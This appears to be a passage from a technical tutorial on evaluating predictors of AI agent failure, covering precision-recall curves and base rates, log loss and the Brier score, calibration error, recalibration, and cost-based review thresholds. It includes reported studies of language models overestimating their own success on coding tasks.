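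The precision-recall curve moves with the base rate, as the chance line and the floor do, because precision depends on the mix of outcomes. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2021) shows how to predict the new curve from the old one. The ROC curve does not change with the base rate. Suppose the success rate of the agent in the running example rises to 0.97 while both recalls stay the same at every threshold. AUROC is still 0.894, but average precision falls from 0.554 to 0.312 for failures and rises from 0.979 to 0.994 for successes, although the predictor is no better or worse at telling the two apart.

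Developers can cause the same effect by accident when they build a test set with as many failures as successes. Boyd and colleagues trained a model to predict who advises whom in a university department. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on test data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but only 0.330 on the original data, which had 24 negatives for each positive.

Several researchers have tried to rescale the area so that it can be compared across base rates. Boyd and colleagues subtract the minimum possible area and divide by the remaining range, so the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. But random guessing in the running example would then score 0.61 for successes and 0.05 for failures, so the rescaled area still depends heavily on the base rate.

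In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) divide by the base rate instead, so guessing scores 1. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models to detect incorrect calls to software tools, with errors as the positive class. Most models scored above 3.5, a clear improvement on guessing. Scores are hard to compare between models because the highest possible score is 1 divided by the base rate. The maximum is 20 for a model that gets 5% of its calls wrong and 6.7 for one that gets 15% wrong.

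It is safer to report the raw figure alongside the base rate, as *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) advises. Readers can then rescale it if they like.

### One reading test, seen from both sides

Hendrycks and Gimpel established the habit of reporting AUPRC twice for predictors of success and error, first with correct answers as the positive class and then with errors, and giving the chance level beside each. They tested a classifier that correctly labelled 95% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. AUPRC rounded to 100% for correct answers, against a chance level of 95%, and was 43% for errors, against a chance level of 5%. Anyone using the predictor to find mistakes would therefore still raise many false alarms, even though the score for correct answers leaves almost no room for improvement.

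*STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) follows the same practice with language models. Its method predicts whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. The model first reasons in short lines and picks an answer. The method then cuts the reasoning off after each line, prompts the model for a final answer, and reads the probability the model gives to the answer it eventually chose. The score is an average of these probabilities, with more weight on later lines, so it is higher when the model favoured its answer throughout than when it switched late.

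In one test, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on the 900 English questions of Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The model answered 89.9% correctly, almost exactly the base rate of the running example. The table compares three of the scores they tested, in percentages, and adds the chance levels.

| Score | AUROC | Success AUPRC | Error AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 89.9 | 10.1 |
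| Output entropy | 55.4 | 91.0 | 12.0 |
| Share of steps that favour the final answer | 78.7 | 97.2 | 49.8 |
| Temporally weighted score | 84.2 | 97.5 | 46.5 |

Output entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote. The other two columns show that it is barely better than guessing, although its success AUPRC of 91.0 would look excellent if reported alone. Moving from entropy to the weighted score raises success AUPRC by 6.4 points and error AUPRC by 34.5.

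The values in the success column are also so close to 100 that they barely separate good scores from better ones. On Llama-3-8B, which answered 89.4% of the same questions correctly, the weighted score had a success AUPRC of 98.6, about one point higher than on Qwen, and an error AUPRC of 67.3, about 21 points higher.

The score in the third row of the table is the share of reasoning steps at which the model already preferred its final answer. It loses to the weighted score on AUROC but wins on error AUPRC, so the choice between them depends on which metric is more trustworthy when classes are imbalanced. The 3.3-point lead may also be an accident. Only about 90 answers were wrong, and since the chains of reasoning usually had fewer than ten steps, the score can take only a few values and many questions must have tied scores. Yu and colleagues define the area as an integral but don't specify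 how to interpolate between tied groups.

Error AUPRC is a poor way to compare rankings across benchmarks, because their base rates differ. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, Qwen answered 70.6% correctly, and the weighted score had an error AUPRC of 56.8. That is ten points higher than on Belebele, although the score's AUROC was eight points lower on MMLU. Errors were about three times as common on MMLU, so a flagged answer was more likely to be wrong despite the weaker ranking.

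### A checklist for an unfamiliar plot

1. **Which outcome is positive?** If the caption doesn't name it, look at the right-hand end of the curve. At a recall of 1, precision equals the share of cases in the positive class. A curve that ends at 0.90 for an agent that usually succeeds is a success curve, and it shows very little about how well the predictor finds failures.
2. **Where is the chance line?** Draw it across the plot at the height of that right-hand end. On a success curve, add the minimum curve as well.
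3. **How many failures are in the test set?** A handful of failures makes for a noisy curve. Yeats and colleagues tested on about 225 calls per model, so a model with a 10% error rate contributed only 22 or 23 errors.
4. **Which part of the curve could you use?** Draw the line for your review budget and compare the predictors where they cross it. A lead at a recall of 0.95 is no help to a team that can check only 50 tasks. Choose the threshold itself on separate validation data.
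5. **Does the base rate match your own tasks?** If your agents fail less often than the one in the test, expect lower failure precision at the same recall. Williams's method gives the new value, as long as both recalls stay the same at each threshold.
6. **Do the curves cross?** Davis and Goadrich proved that a predictor whose precision-recall curve is never below another's also has the better ROC curve, and the reverse. When two curves cross, the area decides the winner by averaging over all levels of recall, including those that you will never use.
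7. **How did the software calculate the area?** Look for the words "average precision" or the name of the tool, particularly if the scores are round numbers or the curve has long straight segments.

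## Judging the probabilities: log loss and calibration

If the probabilities are right, several teams can share one success predictor and each apply its own threshold. A manager can also add up 1 − p over a set of tasks to forecast how many will fail. In the running example, this sum is exactly 100.

Neither accuracy nor a ranking measure shows whether the probabilities are right. Suppose a bug changes the predicted probability of success from 0.99 to 0.9999 for the 500 tasks in the top group. The AUROC stays at 0.894, and the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.93. But a user who trusts the new figure expects one failure in 10,000 tasks, although this group has five in 500.

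Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one has confidence that tracks its correctness, because that model's errors stand out. This is true, but calibration alone doesn't make errors stand out. A predictor that assigns 0.9 to every task in the running example is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which tasks to check. Log loss and the Brier score depend on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate successes from failures.

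### Log loss and the Brier score

To calculate log loss, take the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over all N tasks. With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between p and the outcome:

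Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better on both measures, and a predictor that gave every success a p of 1 and every failure a p of 0 would score zero. The table shows how much a single task adds to each score before averaging.

| p | Log loss if it succeeds | Log loss if it fails | Brier if it succeeds | Brier if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
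| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.210 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

In the running example, the 500 tasks at p = 0.99 add 495 × 0.01005 + 5 × 4.605 = 28.0 nats. The other groups add 59.6, 50.0, 33.7 and 25.0. The total is 196.3, so the log loss is 0.196 nats per task. A constant forecast of 0.9 would have a log loss of 0.325. The Brier scores are 0.055 for the predictor and 0.090 for the constant forecast.

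Log loss is easier to interpret when converted back to a probability. The predictor's log loss of 0.196 corresponds to e^−0.196 = 0.82, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 0.72 for the constant forecast.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose a task succeeds with true probability q and the predictor reports p. The expected log loss is

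L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is positive, so L falls while p is below q and rises once p is above it. The minimum is therefore at p = q. For the Brier score, the expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is also lowest at p = q. Scores whose expected value is best at the true probabilities are proper scoring rules. Log loss and the Brier score are *strictly* proper, because any other report does worse on average.

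Some sensible-looking scores, such as the mean absolute error, lack this property. The mean absolute error averages the distance between p and the outcome, so its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the best report is 1 whenever q is above 0.5 and 0 whenever q is below 0.5. In the running example, rounding every probability to 0 or 1 would improve the mean absolute error from 0.110 to 0.070, even though it removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.60. The Brier score would worsen from 0.055 to 0.070, and the log loss would become infinite.

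### Comparing the score with the base rate

A log loss of 0.196 means little on its own. The constant forecast b, where b is the base rate, has a log loss equal to the entropy of the base rate:

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

A constant forecast equal to the base rate b has a log loss of 0.693 when half of the tasks succeed, 0.325 at a base rate of 0.9, and 0.135 at 0.97. Always predicting 97% for an agent that succeeds 97% of the time therefore gives a lower log loss than the predictor in the running example. The Brier score needs the same comparison, because the constant forecast scores b(1 − b), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 to 0.029 at the same three base rates.

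A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (predictor's score / constant forecast's score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one that does only as well as the base rate, and negative for one that does worse. The running example has a skill of 0.40 on log loss and 0.39 on the Brier score. Statisticians call the log-loss version McFadden's R². The evaluator normally takes the base rate from the test set, but nobody knows that rate in advance for live tasks, so the comparison slightly understates the predictor's skill.

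Skill scores don't make results fully comparable across base rates. Suppose the agent improves to a 97% success rate, both recalls stay the same at every threshold, and the developers update the probabilities to match the new failure rates. Log loss falls from 0.196 to 0.088, mostly because the outcomes are less uncertain. Both skill scores fall too, to 0.34 on log loss and 0.23 on the Brier score, although the AUROC has not changed. Comparing predictors on the same tasks is safest.

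### Where the two scores disagree

The bug that turns 0.99 into 0.9999 raises log loss from 0.196 to 0.214. The loss falls by about 0.01 nats for each of the 495 successes in the top group, or 4.9 in total, but rises by 4.6 for each of the five failures, or 23.0 in total. The Brier score hardly changes, because a failure predicted at 0.99 already has a squared error of 0.98, and the maximum is 1.

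Compare a different bug, which leaves the top group alone and changes 0.60 to 0.70 for the 50 tasks in the fourth group.

| Version of the predictor | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1963 | 0.05520 |
| 0.99 becomes 0.9999 | 0.2144 | 0.05525 |
| 0.60 becomes 0.70 | 0.1974 | 0.05570 |

Log loss penalizes the error at the top 16 times as much as the error in the middle, while the Brier score penalizes it only a tenth as much. Both scores are strictly proper, so both put the original first, but they rank the two faulty versions in opposite orders.

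Which order is right depends on the user. A team that skips testing only when the chance of failure is below one in 1,000 would stop testing half of its tasks because of the first bug, and five of those would fail. A team with a threshold of 0.65 would not be affected by that bug, but the second bug would make it accept 50 tasks it should flag. Log loss gives more weight than the Brier score to users for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

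Log loss's sensitivity at the extremes is also a drawback when labels are wrong. Some benchmark tests are flawed, as OpenAI found on SWE-benchVerified, so a correct solution can be recorded as a failure. If the predictor gave that task a 0.9999 probability of success, the wrong label adds 9.2 nats to the total loss, about as much as 900 correct forecasts at 0.99. In a test set with 15 failures, one such label could decide which of two predictors has the lower log loss. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one task to 1.

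A p of exactly 1 for a task that fails gives an infinite log loss. Software usually avoids this by clipping, which means moving any probability too close to 0 or 1 back to a fixed limit. The limit affects the result. If the predictor in the running example gave the top group a p of 1, its log loss would be 0.341 when clipped at 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which is worse than the constant forecast, but 0.203 when clipped at 0.999. Developers should therefore choose the limit before the test, state it, and also apply it to the probabilities that users see.

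### Reliability diagrams

Log loss can be poor because the probabilities are wrong or because they are just uninformative. A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, helps to tell which. The evaluator groups tasks with similar p, then plots the share that succeeded in each group against the group's average p. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

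In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend drawing the calibration plot as a smoothed curve with confidence intervals rather than as separate groups, because how a grouped plot looks depends on where the groups begin and end. They prefer the plot to any single number because a predictor can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

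An ordinary plot can also hide large errors when agents usually succeed. The bug at the top of the running example makes failure seem 100 times less likely, but it moves one point sideways by only 0.0099, about the width of the dot. Plotting the probability of failure on a logarithmic scale would make the error obvious.

The top groups also contain very few failures. With five failures in 500 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so 500 tasks are too few to distinguish a p of 0.99 from 0.98 or 0.995. Even with no failures in 500 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Supporting a p of 0.9999 would take roughly 30,000 tasks without a failure. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to test on at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The running example just meets the lower figure, but Claude Opus 5's 15 failures on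 SWE-bench Verified would leave an average of 1.5 in each of ten equal groups.

### Expected calibration error and its faults

The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, weighted by the number of tasks in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share that succeeded in group g − average p in group g|

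ECE is easy to explain, since a value of 0.10 means that the predictions are off by ten percentage points on average, but it has serious faults.

A constant forecast equal to the base rate has an ECE of zero, although it can't distinguish between tasks. *JUCAL* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer log loss and the Brier score. The problem is worse for strong agents, because even a roughly guessed constant forecast gets a low ECE. In the running example, forecasting 0.95 for every task gives an ECE of just 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of the same effect when accuracy is high.

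On a finite test set, the constant forecast can even score better on calibration than the true probabilities. Observed rates in each group differ from the true probabilities by chance, so a predictor that reports the true probabilities gets an ECE above zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that predicting the observed base rate for every case scores at least as well as predicting the true probabilities on every calibration measure known before the one it introduces.

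Chance errors also make ECE depend on the size of the test set. On 1,000 new tasks of the same kind, the predictor in the running example would have an ECE of about 0.013 on average, despite its perfect calibration. On 100 tasks, it would be about 0.04. The bug at the top adds only 0.005, which would be too small to distinguish from chance error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds in simulations that this bias is larger for better-calibrated models, which makes it hard to measure improvements in a predictor that is already good.

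Grouping can also hide large errors. Evaluators often use ten bins of equal width, so tasks with success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 share a bin. Suppose the bin holds 300 tasks at 0.95 and 500 at 0.99, so that 780 of the 800 succeed, or 97.5%. A predictor that gives 0.96 to the 500 safer tasks and 1.00 to the 300 riskier ones also averages 97.5%, so its ECE is zero. But it ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and its log loss is infinite because 15 of the tasks it gave 1.00 will fail.

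Without bins, ECE can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives essentially this example. Half of the tasks always succeed, half always fail, and the predictor assigns 0.5 to all of them, so its ECE is zero. If it instead assigns 0.501 to the tasks that succeed and 0.499 to those that fail, it separates them perfectly, but its ECE rises to 0.499.

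ECE is still useful as a warning, since a large value on a large test set means that the probabilities are wrong. A small ECE is much weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, and even weaker evidence that they are useful.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts:

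Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps between p and the observed success rate in each group. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's success rate and the base rate, so it measures how far the predictor separates easy tasks from hard ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the Brier score of the constant forecast. The split is exact when all tasks in a group have the same p.

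| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Running example | 0 | 0.0348 | 0.0900 | 0.0552 |
| With 0.9999 at the top | 0.00005 | 0.0348 | 0.0900 | 0.0552 |

The first two forecasts are both perfectly calibrated but differ in resolution. About 70% of the resolution comes from the 50 tasks at p = 0.20, because their success rate is furthest from the base rate.

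The developer can also use the split to decide what to fix. A large calibration error is easy to reduce by adjusting the probabilities, if there are enough past outcomes. Low resolution means the predictor needs better information about the tasks.

### Recalibration

Recalibration uses held-out tasks with known outcomes to fit a function that turns the predictor's p into a better-calibrated probability. The common methods differ in how flexible that function is.

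**Platt scaling** works on the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a straight line with logistic regression:

new log odds = a + c × old log odds

The intercept a moves all the probabilities up or down, and the slope c spreads them out or pulls them together. A fitted slope below 1 means the original probabilities were too extreme. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with fairly few failures.

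**Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a single number T, which is the same as Platt scaling with a = 0 and c = 1/T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it. If a predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to tasks that succeed 20% of the time, temperature scaling can't lower that probability below 0.5.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher p never means a lower chance of success. It sorts the tasks by p and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed success rate falls as p rises. If 100 tasks at p = 0.95 succeed 97% of the time and 100 tasks at p = 0.99 succeed 94% of the time, all 200 get a new p of 0.955.

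This flexibility lets isotonic regression repair the bug in the running example exactly, by mapping 0.9999 back to 0.99. Platt scaling can only approximate this correction, because it has to fit one line through all five groups. But isotonic regression needs more data, and if the top group contains no failures, it gives those tasks a p of exactly 1, which makes the log loss infinite when one of them later fails. With only 15 failures, Platt scaling is the safer choice. It is also well suited to correcting an overall shift in the probabilities, such as the one that resampling the training data causes.

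None of these methods adds information. Platt and temperature scaling leave the ranking unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) applies temperature scaling to an agent's confidence, measured as the average probability of the words in its last step. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 and the Brier score from 0.413 to 0.258, while the AUROC barely moved, from 0.614 to 0.610. Even after scaling, the Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every question would get.

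On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.686 to 0.436. A limited improvement is expected when an agent is confident and usually wrong, because temperature scaling can't lower its confidence below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 48 features of the whole run, such as how confidence changed from step to step. The best version had an ECE of 0.031 on this exam. On GPQA, it had a Brier score of 0.213 and an AUROC of 0.706, so the extra features improved the ranking there as well as the calibration.

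### Which of 32 measures are proper?

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues examined which of 32 common measures give their best expected value to the true probabilities. In their table, a "semi-proper" measure gives its best expected value to the true probabilities but can give the same value to wrong ones.

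| Rating | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | 10 | log loss, log-likelihood, Brier score, Brier skill score, three versions of R² including McFadden's, ECE and two related calibration indices |
| Semi-proper | 9 | AUROC, partial AUROC, AUPRC, the ratio of observed to expected events, calibration intercept and slope, three measures of the value of decisions |
| Improper | 13 | accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, precision, recall and six other measures at a fixed threshold, mean absolute error, discrimination slope |

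They also asked whether each measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

Van Calster and colleagues rate ECE as strictly proper, but this is wrong because the constant forecast, like the true model, has an ECE of zero. They illustrated their ratings with a simulation that compared the true model with ten distorted ones, none of which was a constant forecast. ECE is semi-proper at best, and on a finite test set the constant forecast can have a lower ECE than the true model.

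A case study by Van Calster and colleagues shows how an improper measure can mislead. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than the model predicted. They corrected the probabilities with a method similar to Platt scaling. They fitted and scored the correction on the same women, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

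| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per patient | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at a threshold of 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |

The probabilities improved, yet accuracy fell by ten points. The correction raised the estimated risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. By the reported rates, the model caught about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms. Doctors who choose a 10% threshold are willing to accept up to nine false alarms for each cancer caught, so the correction is slightly worthwhile for them. Measured by accuracy, it is a net loss of 92 correct predictions.

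Van Calster and colleagues leave log loss off their list of essential measures. They prefer to report AUROC and a calibration plot separately, because a single overall score doesn't show whether ranking or calibration needs work. That is good advice for describing one predictor. They agree that strictly proper scores are useful for choosing between two predictors on the same tasks. One predictor may rank better while the other is better calibrated, so a single number helps with that choice.

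### How well do language models forecast their own success?

The easiest way to predict success is to ask the model itself for a probability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, this agent saw the task and could read the code before work began. In another, it reviewed the finished solution, with either an ordinary prompt or an instruction to look for bugs.

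The table adds the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to each model's success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean forecast before the run | AUROC before the run | Brier before the run | Brier after a bug hunt | Brier of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

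Every forecast in the table is worse than the constant one. The constant forecast uses the models' success rates, which are only known in hindsight, but a forecast of 50% for every task would have scored 0.25 and also beaten them all. The AUROCs are uncertain because there were few successes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

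Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped, but in different ways for different models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the forecasts almost uniformly, by about 0.11 on successful tasks and 0.12 on failed ones. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews did better, cutting ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But those reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so after recalibration they can't have added much to the knowledge that about a third of the solutions were correct. For Claude Opus 4.5, asking for bugs lowered the forecasts twice as much on failures as on successes and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that the reviewer found real problems, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

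Overconfidence also appears on easier tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used 32 attempts per task, which gives a much better estimate of each task's true success rate than a single attempt. On 100 agent tasks in a computer terminal, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 and 38 points for two small models. On one task in a second, harder set, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

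GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the first set, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. It solved 72.8% of those tasks, so a constant forecast of 0.728 would have scored 0.20 or better. This much stronger model's forecasts scored close to the constant forecast, but no better. An agent can also update its forecast as it works. For that case, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the chance of eventual success given the run so far.

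Asking models about something other than confidence may predict failure better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, such as the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Part of that gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results.

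Adding effort to confidence raised McFadden's R² by up to 0.14 for open models on the hard tasks, so the effort rating carried information that confidence did not. Because an effort rating such as 7 out of 10 is not a probability, a developer would have to convert it by fitting a logistic regression to past outcomes, which requires the same held-out failures as any other recalibration.

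## Judging the consequences: costs and the threshold they imply

In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy and a threshold of 0.9 gives the highest balanced accuracy. Neither measure accounts for the cost of a review or the damage done by an undetected failure. Decision theory derives the threshold from those two amounts and evaluates a predictor by the total cost of acting on its probabilities.

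### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a review costs C, always repairs a failure and never damages a success. An accepted failure costs L, and an accepted success costs nothing. Flagging a task then costs C whatever happens, while accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > C, or equivalently 1 − p > C/L

so the threshold on p is 1 − C/L. If a failure takes eight hours to put right and a review takes one hour, the user should flag every task with p below 0.875. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when a review costs half as much as a missed failure. Flores and colleagues trace this model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by A. Angstrom.

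If C = 1 and L = 12 in the running example, the threshold is 11/12, or about 0.917, which flags the same 200 tasks as a threshold of 0.9.

| Threshold | Reviews | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 770 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 580 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 440 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 | 560 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Reviewing the 100 tasks at p = 0.80 costs 100 and saves 240 by preventing 20 failures, but reviewing the 300 tasks at p = 0.95 costs 300 and saves only 180 by preventing 15. Without a predictor, a team would do best to review everything, and the predictor saves it 560 compared with that. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would reduce this saving by 330.

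The base rate doesn't appear in the rule, because calibrated probabilities already contain it. Suppose the agent improves until it succeeds at 97% of tasks, both recalls stay the same at every threshold, and the developers update the probabilities. Tasks that had a 20% chance of failure now have a 6.5% chance, which is below 1/12, so the user accepts them. The number of reviews falls from 200 to about 61 per 1,000 tasks, but the threshold is still 0.917, because neither cost has changed. The best threshold for balanced accuracy, however, would have moved to 0.97.

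The rule needs calibrated probabilities. The bug that squares every p turns 0.95 into 0.9025, so a user who reviews every task with p below 0.917 would review 300 more tasks, raising the total cost from 440 to 560.

Costs are also easy to write down wrongly. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its official cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost.

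A developer makes the same mistake by counting the cost of a review only when the task succeeds. The rule then becomes 1 − p > C/(C + L). With C = 1 and L = 2, the user would flag tasks with a failure chance above one third instead of one half. These include the 50 tasks at p = 0.60, where the reviews cost 50 and save 40.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide whether a prediction model is worth using. Vickers and Elkin introduced their method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), using models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment.

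For a success predictor, the equivalent is the cost ratio c = C/L, the chance of failure at which a review just pays for itself. Net benefit is

net benefit = (flagged failures / N) − (flagged successes / N) × c / (1 − c)

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as caught failures. With C = 1 and L = 12, catching a failure saves 12 − 1 = 11 and a false alarm wastes 1, so a false alarm counts as 1/11 of a catch. The running example has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.120/11 = 0.069. Over 1,000 tasks, using the predictor is therefore worth as much as catching about 69 failures with no false alarms. Each catch saves 11 units, which gives the 760 units saved by using the best threshold instead of accepting everything.

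A decision curve plots net benefit against the cost ratio, with the threshold set to match each ratio. The plot also shows the two policies that need no predictor: accepting everything, which always has a net benefit of zero, and rejecting everything.

| Cost of a missed failure | Cost ratio | Tasks flagged | Net benefit of the predictor | Net benefit of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
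| 50 reviews | 0.02 | 500 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| 12 reviews | 0.083 | 200 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 4 reviews | 0.25 | 100 | 0.047 | −0.200 |
| 2 reviews | 0.50 | 50 | 0.030 | −0.800 |

The predictor beats both simple policies when the cost ratio is between 0.01 and 0.80. Below that range even the safest tasks are worth reviewing, and above it no task is worth reviewing.

Readers should compare the curves at one cost ratio at a time, because a caught failure is worth 49 reviews in the top row and only one in the bottom row. If a review costs 1 in both rows, the predictor saves 250 in the top row and 30 in the bottom row, even though its lead over the better simple policy is six times as large in the bottom row (0.030, compared with 0.005).

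*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a curve for the best net benefit the same ranking could achieve with perfect calibration. The gap between the two curves shows how much recalibration alone would gain. With the squaring bug, for example, the net benefit at a cost ratio of 1/12 is 0.058, and recalibration would restore it to 0.069.

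### Log loss and the Brier score as average costs

A developer may not know the cost ratio, or may be building a predictor for many users whose ratios differ. The developer can then average the cost over all the ratios, as both common proper scores do.

With L = 1, a review costs c. With a perfect predictor, the user would review only the failures. Compared with that, a false alarm adds a cost of c, and a missed failure adds 1 − c because the user loses 1 but avoids the cost of the review. Flores and colleagues call this excess cost "regret".

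Now take a single task with predicted success probability p. A user flags it when c is below 1 − p. If the task fails, the users with higher cost ratios have missed it, and each loses 1 − c. Adding up their losses gives

∫ (1 − c) dc from 1 − p to 1 = p² / 2

If the task succeeds, the users with cost ratios below 1 − p have reviewed it for nothing, and each loses c:

∫ c dc from 0 to 1 − p = (1 − p)² / 2

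The Brier score for the same task is p² if the task fails and (1 − p)² if it succeeds. It is therefore twice the average regret when every cost ratio between 0 and 1 has equal weight. Flores and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of the theorem in their main text, but the proof in their appendix ends with it, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also includes it. The factor doesn't affect which predictor scores better, but it is needed to convert a score into a cost. The running example's Brier score of 0.055 means an average regret of 0.028 missed failures per task.

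Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)] on each cost ratio. For a failure, the factor 1 − c cancels and leaves

∫ (1/c) dc from 1 − p to 1 = −ln(1 − p)

For a success, the factor c cancels and leaves

∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from 0 to 1 − p = −ln p

These are the two halves of the log loss formula, with no extra factor. The weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, which is why log loss is so sensitive to extreme probabilities. Flores and colleagues describe this weighting as uniform over the log odds of the cost ratio.

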